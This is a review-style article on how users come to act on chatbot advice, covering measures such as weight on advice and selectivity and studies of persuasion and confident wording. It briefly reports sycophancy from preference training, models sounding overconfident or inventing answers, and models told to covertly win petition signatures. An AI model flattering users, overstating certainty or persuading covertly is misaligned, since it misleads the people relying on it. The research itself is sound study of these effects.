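# What Makes Users Act on a Language Model's Advice

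## What it means to act on a model's advice, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing a vast body of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users exchange messages with such a model, and many people ask them what to do about a symptom, a debt or a marriage. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer surveys and usage data suggest up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Uptake is when a user does or chooses what the model advised. Research on uptake borrows from two older fields, the psychology of how people take advice from one another and the study of how people use, misuse and ignore automated equipment.

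Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that she dislikes her job, has two months' wages in the bank and is thinking of resigning. The model advises her to stay until she has another offer. Five things could now be true of her, though everyday speech doesn't distinguish them. She may trust the model, meaning she expects it to serve her well where she can't check for herself. She may like the answer, perhaps because it was kind or well written. She may have changed her opinion and now think waiting is wiser. Such a change in what a user believes or favours is persuasion, whether or not she acts on it. She may rely on the answer, which means using it in her decision. Finally, she may act on it by staying in her job and applying for others, and only this counts as uptake.

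A user can trust a model, rely on it or follow its advice without doing all three. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a state of mind and reliance as behaviour, and notes that the wish to save time or effort also drives reliance. A user in a hurry may therefore rely on a model she hardly trusts. She may also rely on it without following its advice. For example, if the model advises her to stay in her job, but she resigns because she accepts its estimate that a job search takes six weeks and concludes that her savings will cover that time, its answer has shaped her decision against its recommendation. Or she may follow the advice without relying on it, staying in the job because she already intended to.

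Questionnaires about trust are a poor stand-in for behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier experiments in which people's reported trust in a machine diverged from their use of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring trust and behaviour separately. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), participants read an expert assessment of a flood-barrier project in an invented city, then chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts. Before and after the chat, the study measured persuasion by asking participants to rate their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and reliance by asking them to approve or reject the experts' budget. A separate questionnaire measured trust. Some changes to the assistant's style shifted the confidence ratings without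 detectably shifting the budget decisions.

### What a developer can change in a reply

A developer first trains a model to predict text using a very large collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor adviser. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Typically, people or other models compare candidate replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. The model therefore learns the raters' preferences, both good and bad. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding replies whether or not they are correct, and that this kind of training can increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

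Researchers can vary a model's advice with less effort through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, gives the model before the user writes anything. Luettgau and colleagues used system prompts alone to make eight versions of one adviser from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompts either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, asked for concrete steps or general advice, and included or left out personal information about the user. Yazan and colleagues prescribed the layout of each answer (a one-sentence reply, three bullet points, a closing sentence) and made a warm version by adding greetings, praise and emojis. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave some models a summary of an intake survey and others a running summary of the user's earlier conversations.

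A developer can change how confident a reply sounds, how long it is, how many concrete steps and reasons it contains, how warm it is and how closely it fits the user. The user's bank balance and how badly she wants to leave are outside the developer's control, and may well have more effect on what she does.

### Weight on advice

Some advice comes as a number, and then a researcher can measure how far the user moves towards it. The standard procedure has three steps. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets that used this procedure, with this formula or a close variant:

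weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the unhappy employee plans to save £200 a month before she resigns. The model advises £400, and she settles on £275. She has moved £75 of a possible £200, so her weight on advice is 75 ÷ 200 = 0.375. The weight would be 0 if she had stuck to £200 and 1 if she had adopted £400.

A weight of 0.375 is ordinary. In the datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% towards those with neutral descriptions and 48% towards those who sounded expert. Psychologists usually regard these figures as too low. They treat 0.5 as a sensible weight because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. That benchmark suits estimates from two people of similar skill. A user should move more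 than halfway towards the advice of a model with far more knowledge than she has, and hardly at all if the advice rests on a misreading of her situation. A high weight is therefore evidence that the advice influenced her, but not that the influence was welcome.

An average weight can also hide what individuals do. Love and colleagues give the example of a participant who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright the other 30%. Her mean weight is 0.3, though she never moves only part of the way toward the advice. It helps to look at the spread of weights as well as the mean.

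The formula breaks down when the advice matches the user's first answer. If the model also recommends £200, the bottom of the fraction is zero. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, also mentions this problem. A user who then saves £200 may be following the model or ignoring it, and her answer is the same either way. *Belief Revision and Delusions* therefore excluded the 2.33% of answers in which the advice and the first answer matched. The formula also gives absurd results when the two are close. If the model advises £205 and the user settles on £215, her weight is 15 ÷ 5 = 3, though she changed her answer by only £15. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting with AI advice, dropped every case in which the advice was less than five units from the first answer. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove cases in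 which the model confirmed what the user already thought, and that confirmation may be what leads a user to act on a plan.

Users sometimes move past the advice. A user who planned to save £200, hears £400 and decides on £450 has a weight of 1.25. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases in the literature, and researchers by convention count the weight as 1. If she instead reacts against the advice and cuts her saving to £125, the formula gives −0.375. Researchers often raise such values to 0, as in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, where 2.67% of the weights fell below 0 or above 1. The sleep study's version of the formula ignores plus and minus signs, so a drop to £125 gives +0.375, the same weight as a rise to £275. A researcher who uses that version has to pick out the contrary cases by hand.

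Most of the advice people ask a chat assistant for is not a number, and a choice such as whether to stay or resign has no halfway point. For choices like this, researchers count how often people who first disagreed with the advice switch to it, a measure Ibrahim and colleagues call the switch fraction. A plain count of agreement is a weaker measure because it includes everyone who agreed from the start.

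Some advice is several numbers at once. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. They drew a line between the two recommendations, with the conservative one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1, and found the point on it nearest to each participant's portfolio. In symbols, with r_C and r_A for the two recommendations and p for the participant's portfolio, all as lists of eleven percentages:

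position of p = (r_A − r_C) · (p − r_C) ÷ ‖r_A − r_C‖²

In an example with only two products, the conservative advice puts 20% in shares and the aggressive advice puts 70%. If people who saw the conservative advice end with 30% in shares on average, and those who saw the aggressive advice end with 50%, the groups sit at 0.2 and 0.6 on the line from the conservative advice (0) to the aggressive advice (1). The difference of 0.4 means that 40% of the gap between the two pieces of advice carried over into people's choices.

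No formula of this sort works for a long conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a user may accept one suggestion in a reply and reject another, and that a model can influence a user over many turns without recommending anything. Many users also start without an answer of their own, so there is no baseline for measuring how much they changed their minds.

### What researchers count as acting

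The simplest outcome to collect is whether people say they intend to act on the advice. Akbulut and colleagues had participants talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days and rate statements, including one about whether they would act on its advice. Agreeing with such a statement doesn't commit participants to anything. They may agree out of politeness, or sincerely intend to talk to their manager and then find the conversation harder than they expected.

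Researchers can observe the choices people make in a task. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, built a trivia game in which participants saw a question and the opening of a model's reply, such as a statement that it was certain, but never the answer. They could rely on the model, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look the answer up later, for zero points. The design isolates the effect of wording very well. But the points did not affect anyone's pay, and a wrong guess about a capital city matters much less than a resignation letter. The budget vote in the flood-barrier study has the same weakness. Yazan and colleagues call the vote "a stated decision rather than an observed action".

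Some experiments make choices more serious by attaching money to them. The pension balance in the Korean experiment was hypothetical, but Choi and colleagues paid each participant a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won that depended on how the chosen portfolio fared in a simulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment on real charitable giving, separate from its tests of attitude change. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) let participants give away part of a bonus and also invited them to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and completed every step. Donating and signing are real actions, but these took little money or effort, and the participants were in a paid survey that held their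 attention. The models in this experiment were also instructed to persuade people towards a cause, whereas the employee asked for help with a problem of her own.

Only a later self-report covers what users do in their ordinary lives. Luettgau and colleagues recorded participants' intentions straight after a 20-minute conversation and asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice. They warn that participants may misremember or say what they think the researchers hope to hear. The answers also depend on what users count as following advice. A user whose model suggested updating her CV, talking to a friend and waiting for an offer can truthfully say she followed the advice if she has only talked to the friend.

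Experiments that measure real behaviour are hard to run with large personal stakes, for both ethical and practical reasons. A finding that holds in a game, with real money and in later reports deserves more confidence than a large effect on only one of these measures.

### Random assignment and the control conversation

A developer might find in its logs that users who received detailed replies acted on them more often. The detail may be the cause. But a user who has almost decided to resign tends to write a long, specific message, which draws a detailed reply, so her resolve would explain both the detail and the action. Luettgau and colleagues warn that this could affect their own correlations, since a participant's motivation may influence what the chatbot writes and, independently, whether she follows it.

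Randomly assigning each person a version of the model addresses the problem. The groups then have similar proportions of resolute and hesitant people, and are also similar in ways nobody thought to measure. The larger the groups, the more similar they tend to be. If one group acts on the advice more often, by a margin too large to be due to chance, the version of the model caused the difference.

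Randomisation cannot show which feature of a version caused an effect. When Yazan and colleagues had their assistant explain things in terms of the user's background, its answers were also about 21 words longer, so any effect could come from the tailoring or from the extra length.

Comparing two versions shows which one influences people more. To learn whether the advice has any effect at all, a researcher also needs a comparison group that did not get it, because some people would have acted anyway. If 60 in 100 people sign a petition after a persuasive conversation and 45 in 100 sign without one, the conversation added 15 percentage points. The comparison group should still talk to a chatbot, since any friendly conversation may improve people's mood or make them more eager to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat about a neutral topic and then showed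 them the same petition.

A controlled comparison is harder to arrange for personal advice. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the control participants talked with a chatbot about hobbies, which separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of chatting with a supportive machine. But the hobby chatbot also gave suggestions, and more than half of the control participants later reported following them. The study therefore compares two kinds of advice, and the gap between the groups probably understates how much people do because a model suggested it.

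### Selectivity

These measures capture how much people follow a model's advice, but not whether they follow it when they should. A single uptake figure doesn't separate overreliance, which is accepting wrong answers, from underreliance, which is rejecting right ones. Selectivity accounts for both by subtracting the rate at which users follow bad advice from the rate at which they follow good advice.

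Suppose users follow 90% of a model's good advice and 60% of its bad advice. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 30 points. If the developer adds a feature, such as a more confident tone, that raises the rates to 95% and 65%, users follow more advice but selectivity is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. A different feature might raise the first rate to 95% and cut the second to 50%. If half the advice is good, overall uptake falls from 75% to 72.5%, while selectivity rises to 45 points. A developer who measured only uptake would keep only the first feature.

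This test applies to every feature of a reply, from its length to its warmth. It is not enough on its own, because the value of extra uptake also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose users become five percentage points more likely to follow both good and bad advice. If 900 of 1,000 suggestions are good, users follow 45 more good ones and 5 more bad ones, which is worthwhile unless the bad ones are ruinous. If only 500 are good, they follow 25 more of each.

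Calculating selectivity requires knowing which advice was good. In a trivia game the researcher has the answers, but no one has a verified answer to whether the employee should resign. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by their outcomes, such as whether the user reached her goal and how she fared, measured weeks later if necessary. Even then, the researcher can't observe what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

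## How often people act on a model's advice, and whether changed opinions predict it

In July 2025 Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants first chose a part of their lives (health, careers or relationships) and answered sixteen questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group spent the same time talking to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% returned for a second session two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

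Neither figure is the share of people who acted because a model told them to. Some people say yes to such questions whatever they have done. If 30% of participants in each group would do so, the rate of following among everyone else would be about 65% for personal advice and 42% for hobby tips. If half would, the rates drop to 51% and 19%. The reported rates therefore depend heavily on how many people answer this way. The gap between personal advice and hobby tips is more reliable. If the same share of each group always says yes, the gap grows from 16 points to 23 when that share is 30%, and to 32 when it is half. The gap would shrink if talking about a marriage or an illness made people more eager to say yes than talking about gardening did, which is quite possible.

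The control rate may also be high because the hobby chatbot offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and a tip to try a new board game is easy and pleasant to follow.

We also can't tell from the hobby group how many participants would have done what the model suggested without its advice. For example, a man who tells a chatbot that he sleeps badly may already have decided to stop drinking coffee after lunch, which the chatbot is very likely to suggest.

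Participants who said straight after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report, weeks later, that they had. This is some evidence that the reports are accurate, but people who tend to give agreeable answers would produce the same pattern.

The researchers varied safety, concreteness and personal information independently across the eight versions of GPT-4o, so comparing participants with and without each feature isolates its effect. The safety prompt listed precautions, such as referring the user to an expert where necessary. The prompt for concrete steps instructed the model to help like a counsellor rather than a good friend.

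Only the personal details reliably increased how often people followed the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. The safety and actionability instructions made no detectable difference. The actionability result is only weak evidence that concrete steps don't help, because that instruction barely raised advice density.

### Serious problems and weighty advice

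Luettgau and colleagues tested whether the 75.6% rate came mainly from people following trivial suggestions. They had a model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, then combined the three grades into one measure of stakes. The rate of following advice did not detectably depend on the stakes, and more than 60% of participants reported following even high-stakes advice. The rate did vary somewhat with the severity of the problem. People followed advice most often on moderately severe problems and least often on the most severe ones, where 62% still said they had followed it.

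The trial is not a strong test of the researchers' conclusion that users don't adjust their reliance to what is at stake, though the conclusion may be right. The researchers measured stakes rather than assigning them at random. Users facing larger decisions may be both warier and more in need of guidance, and these two tendencies could cancel out. The estimate leaned towards users following advice less at higher stakes, with a range that only just included zero.

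The trial also can't show whether people reject bad advice, because they received hardly any. A separate model screened every message and replaced the harmful ones, and a later review judged only 0.09% of messages potentially harmful. People who followed the advice reported better well-being afterwards, but so did people who followed hobby tips. Overall, people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the chat and no different at the follow-up.

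### Decisions with money attached

In the Korean pension experiment, Choi and colleagues recorded each portfolio before and after the advice, so they could measure whether people followed it without asking them. About 37% of the difference between the aggressive and conservative recommendations reached the final portfolios (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For example, the aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one, and people who saw it ended with about 14 points more in those products than people who saw the conservative one.

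This share, which the researchers call pass-through, leaves out changes that people would have made without the advice, while weight on advice can also count those changes. For example, in a pension with only two products, the conservative advice might put 20% in shares and the aggressive advice 70%. A participant starts with 10% in shares, ignores the recommendation, and settles on 15% after looking at the table again. If she saw the conservative advice, she has moved 5 points of a possible 10, so her weight on advice is 0.5. If she saw the aggressive advice, it is 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.08. Pass-through for people like her is zero, because they end at 15% in either group.

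Pass-through has the opposite weakness, since an average across groups can't show whether everyone moved a third of the way or a third of the people moved all the way. Choi and colleagues therefore used individual weights, which measure how far each person moved towards the recommendation. In their study, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had seen. Participants who made changes moved about halfway on average, with a mean weight of 0.51. Counting the others as zero lowers the mean to 0.41, which lies between the averages that Bailey and colleagues found for neutral and expert-sounding advisers.

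People were poor judges of when they needed the advice. After the task, 27% believed that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the model's, and only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed it moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for the rest. But they gave this opinion after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. The advice mostly changed how much risk people took and made no detectable difference to return relative to risk.

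Advice had no visible effect on average behaviour in a study of donations. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant or received no advice.

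Participants rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. The differences were about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which psychologists consider large. The AI also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

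Maier and colleagues suggest that the AI and human advisers had the same effect because they gave much the same advice. When advisers named a sum, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it accommodated the user.

This explains why the AI did no better than a person, but it doesn't show that people ignore AI advice. Nobody had told the advisers to push donations up or down. An adviser who endorses every user's plan changes no donations, and one who raises some donations and lowers others can leave the average unchanged. The sample was also modest, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval for the AI's effect, compared with no advice, of about £10 less to £1 more.

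Results are very different when a chatbot promotes a particular choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants believed that the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest.

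Disliking AI advice also seems to do little to stop people from following it. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso examines whether algorithm aversion, a preference for human over AI advisers, changes how much people use the advice they get. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe the method they used in two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, at what is now City St George's, University of London. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game for real rewards, with advice from either a person or an AI. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Russian for "Do you hate neural networks?"), reports on City St George's experiments with 1,250 people, which appear to continue this work. He reports that participants preferred human advice, but AI advice changed their investments just as much.

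In the London experiment people preferred the human adviser, and in the donation experiment they rated the AI more highly, but in neither case did the favoured adviser have more effect on what they did with money.

### Following wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. To make the advice wrong, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. Online text rarely mentions such details, so a language model tends to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

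In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. The rates were then 44% without access and 3% with it. A third experiment also recorded accuracy and confidence. With access to the AI, the share of correct responses fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

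People were more careful with the AI's advice when money was at stake. In some groups, each correct answer earned 10 cents, each wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. In the third experiment, participants with this incentive asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Their accuracy with the AI rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% that people with the same incentive achieved without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, whether or not people wanted it. The incentive still doubled accuracy, from 7% to 14%, which suggests that people were rejecting more of the advice.

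This seems to conflict with the UK trial, where stakes made no detectable difference. The film experiments are the better test of cause and effect, because participants were randomly assigned to have money at stake or not. But both results could be correct, because losing 10 cents on a trivia question is very different from making a decision about a job or a marriage, and people can know that a film question has a right answer in a way they can't with a question about their marriage.

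The film experiments also don't show that money made people better at telling good advice from bad. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so anyone who became warier of advice in general would have scored better. To test this, Marcoccia and colleagues would have needed to include questions that the model answered correctly. Their results do show that people often adopt a wrong answer even when they are free to give none, and that doing so makes them more confident.

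### Changed opinions and signed petitions

Much of the research on AI influence measures only people's opinions after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in the same people to check whether measuring opinions can substitute for measuring actions. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, collecting 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, pig farming and child poverty, then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to win their signature without revealing that aim.

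Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants donated an extra 8p on average, about 5% of their bonus. In the second, they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation behind the petition.

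The researchers then tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also led to the most signatures. The first experiment had fifteen conditions, using each of five models with three kinds of prompt. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation across them was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

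The two correlations use only fifteen and eight data points. By the standard approximation, the first is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with one from −0.60 to 0.79. Chance variation in the estimates also makes a real relationship harder to detect. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference in signing rates between any two strategies has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, and the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. These correlations therefore neither establish nor rule out a link between opinion and action.

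Participants' reports of how much they had learned provide stronger evidence. Across the same conditions, these reports correlated very closely with the effect on support for the petition (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but only weakly and negatively with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Fifteen or eight conditions were evidently enough to reveal a strong relationship with support, but no strong relationship with signing appeared.

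The prompts that told models to argue with facts and evidence about the issue followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, they moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by about the same amount (12 percentage points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, the information strategy changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies.

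The other strategies drew on well-known ideas from psychology. One had the model stir empathy and outrage, and another had it encourage participants to imagine regretting inaction. A third appealed to participants' view of themselves as people who act on their values, and a fourth gave evidence that individual signatures make a difference. Leading people through a series of small commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A combined prompt, which let the model choose freely among all of these, raised it the most, by 23.7. Every strategy raised signing, and which one the model used mattered less than whether the conversation took place.

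Hackenburg and colleagues explain the mismatch using political scientists' distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. A sceptic who hears good arguments may become less opposed but still not sign, while a supporter may sign because someone asked her to, without changing her mind. A check suggested that supporters' opinions did not change less merely because they were already near the top of the scale. The analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

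It fits personal advice rather well. The employee who wants to leave her job may already agree that she should find another one first. She may still need to send a first application, and more facts about the job market would not necessarily get her to do it. Her opinion may still matter, because the correlations compare prompts with one another. A person who supports a petition may be much more likely to sign it than a person who opposes it.

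Opinion may also matter more when an action requires more than a minute's attention in a paid survey. Someone who thinks resigning would be a mistake is unlikely to resign just because a chatbot helped her plan the letter. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of more consequential behaviour, such as vaccination and dieting.

Even with those limits, a study that measures only opinions cannot show which features of a reply lead people to act. In the second experiment, the information prompt changed opinions the most of the eight prompts but produced the fewest signatures. Some of the other prompts produced no significant change in opinion, but each of these raised signing by more than 16 points.

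## How confident the answer sounds

A developer can change how sure a reply sounds without changing what it recommends. Suppose the employee who wants to resign asks how long it will take her to find another job. The model could reply that it will take about three months, that it will definitely take about three months, or that it isn't sure but would guess about three months. The estimate is the same each time, but she may plan her savings differently depending on which reply she gets.

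"Confidence" can refer to three things. The first is the model's internal probability for its answer. A model writes one short piece of text at a time and computes a probability for every piece that could come next. On a question with four lettered options, a researcher with access to these figures can read off the probability of each letter, but users never see them. The second is a number that the model states, such as "I'm 80% sure". The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the internal probability. The third is expressed confidence, which depends on the wording. A reply can be emphatic ("I'm certain"), hedged ("I'm not sure, but") or plain, and in everyday use the wording is usually the only indication of confidence that a user sees.

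Researchers can check any of the three against how often the answers are right. In this invented example, a model states its confidence in 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points overconfident |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | none |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points underconfident |

The model is calibrated only in the middle row. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each row: (100 × 20 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 10) ÷ 200 = 12.5 points.

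Good calibration alone doesn't help a user spot mistakes. The model got 135 of the 200 answers right, or 67.5%. If every answer had come with a stated confidence of 67.5%, the calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't use the confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would score about 50%.

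*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all three kinds of confidence in 23 small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the wording and then the stated percentages. The models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. When some of the models answered in their own words, the internal probabilities were no longer the best calibrated. Their calibration error was about 54 points, compared with 49 for the wording, and both figures are very poor.

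Wording is also imprecise. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages what probability an AI's wording conveyed, and let them answer with a range. For the English phrases, the average range was 39% to 61%. A number would be more precise, but numbers were the least reliable signal in these models.

### Plain, emphatic and hedged answers

Two early experiments did much to raise the question of how this wording affects users. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play an earlier version of the *REL-A.I* trivia game, with questions about obscure capital cities. Participants relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often. After a hedged opening, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

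Participants evidently took answers without hedges to be confident. This matters because the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely hedged. With a basic prompt, only about 5% of their answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such markers, the models gave more emphatic answers than hedged ones, and 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

The game probably exaggerates how much wording matters, since participants didn't know the capitals, couldn't see the AI's answer and had nothing else to judge by. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, by contrast, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let 404 US adults use any source they liked to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw full answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For some of these participants, half of the answers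 began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | "It's not clear" | "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
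| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

When the system said "I'm not sure," participants agreed with it less, were less willing to use it and answered more accurately. An impersonal hedge also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither hedge changed participants' beliefs about how capable or honest the system was.

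The evidence that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones is mixed. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. In the first-person group it fell less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and that drop could have been due to chance. Perhaps "It's not clear" made people doubt the particular answer, while "I'm not sure" made them doubt the system. Participants' explanations fit this reading, since about 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

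### The same words in other languages

Both experiments used only English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people play the trivia game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each of those three languages. Participants relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

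The researchers also measured how often emphatic answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this happened 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. They multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that a user relies on a wrong, emphatic answer:

- English: 0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 7.5%
- Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 ≈ 11.7%

This is the risk from each emphatic answer, and it doesn't account for how often a model gives one. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges, while in German 53% were emphatic. A Japanese user would therefore see fewer emphatic answers than a German user. But the extra hedging may not protect Japanese users much, because participants were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

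Terranova and colleagues' Japanese annotators took emphatic phrases to express less certainty than speakers of most of the other languages did. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two seem to conflict, because Terranova and colleagues measured how sure the AI sounded and the other study measured whether people would rely on it. In a language where speakers routinely soften what they say, a listener may still act on a mild phrase. A developer who tunes a model's wording on English speakers can't assume that the translation will have the same effect.

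### Accepting an answer and giving up a position

If emphatic wording makes users rely more on advice, it should also change their beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested this with 304 US adults. Each participant judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest at 50, so everyone had to take a side. Participants then read an AI reply and could move the slider again. The replies were worded with low, medium or high confidence and were either brief or detailed, with the detailed ones containing more facts, statistics and sources.

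Medium-confidence replies moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position on average, compared with 13.2 for high confidence and 10.6 for low. Compared with low-confidence replies, medium-confidence replies also roughly doubled the odds that people would switch sides, while high-confidence replies did not detectably raise them. Detail more than doubled the odds of a switch and added almost 4 points to the average movement.

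In this experiment, "medium confidence" replies were plain statements with no confidence marker, and the researchers noticed that their model wrote this way by default. The result is therefore similar to that of the trivia game. In both experiments, plain statements influenced people at least about as much as emphatic ones, and more than hedged ones. The size of plain wording's advantage over emphatic wording is less certain, because Wu and colleagues mainly compared each with hedged replies.

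The gap between emphatic and hedged wording was enormous in the trivia game but undetectable here in how often people changed sides. The most likely reason is that accepting an answer when you have none is different from giving up a position. If the employee has no idea how much notice her contract requires, "It's definitely one month" settles the matter. If she has already decided to resign, accepting "You should definitely stay" means admitting she was wrong, and the emphasis gives her no reason to do that and may even make the adviser seem careless.

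Some of the results fit this explanation. People with stronger initial beliefs shifted less and switched less often, and the wording made more difference to people with weak beliefs. But tone may also have mattered less here because participants read whole replies with arguments and evidence to assess, while the trivia players saw only an opening phrase. Markers of conviction did not explain AI's advantage over human persuaders either. An experiment that varied both prior commitment and the amount of evidence could separate the two explanations.

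### When hedging makes users more selective

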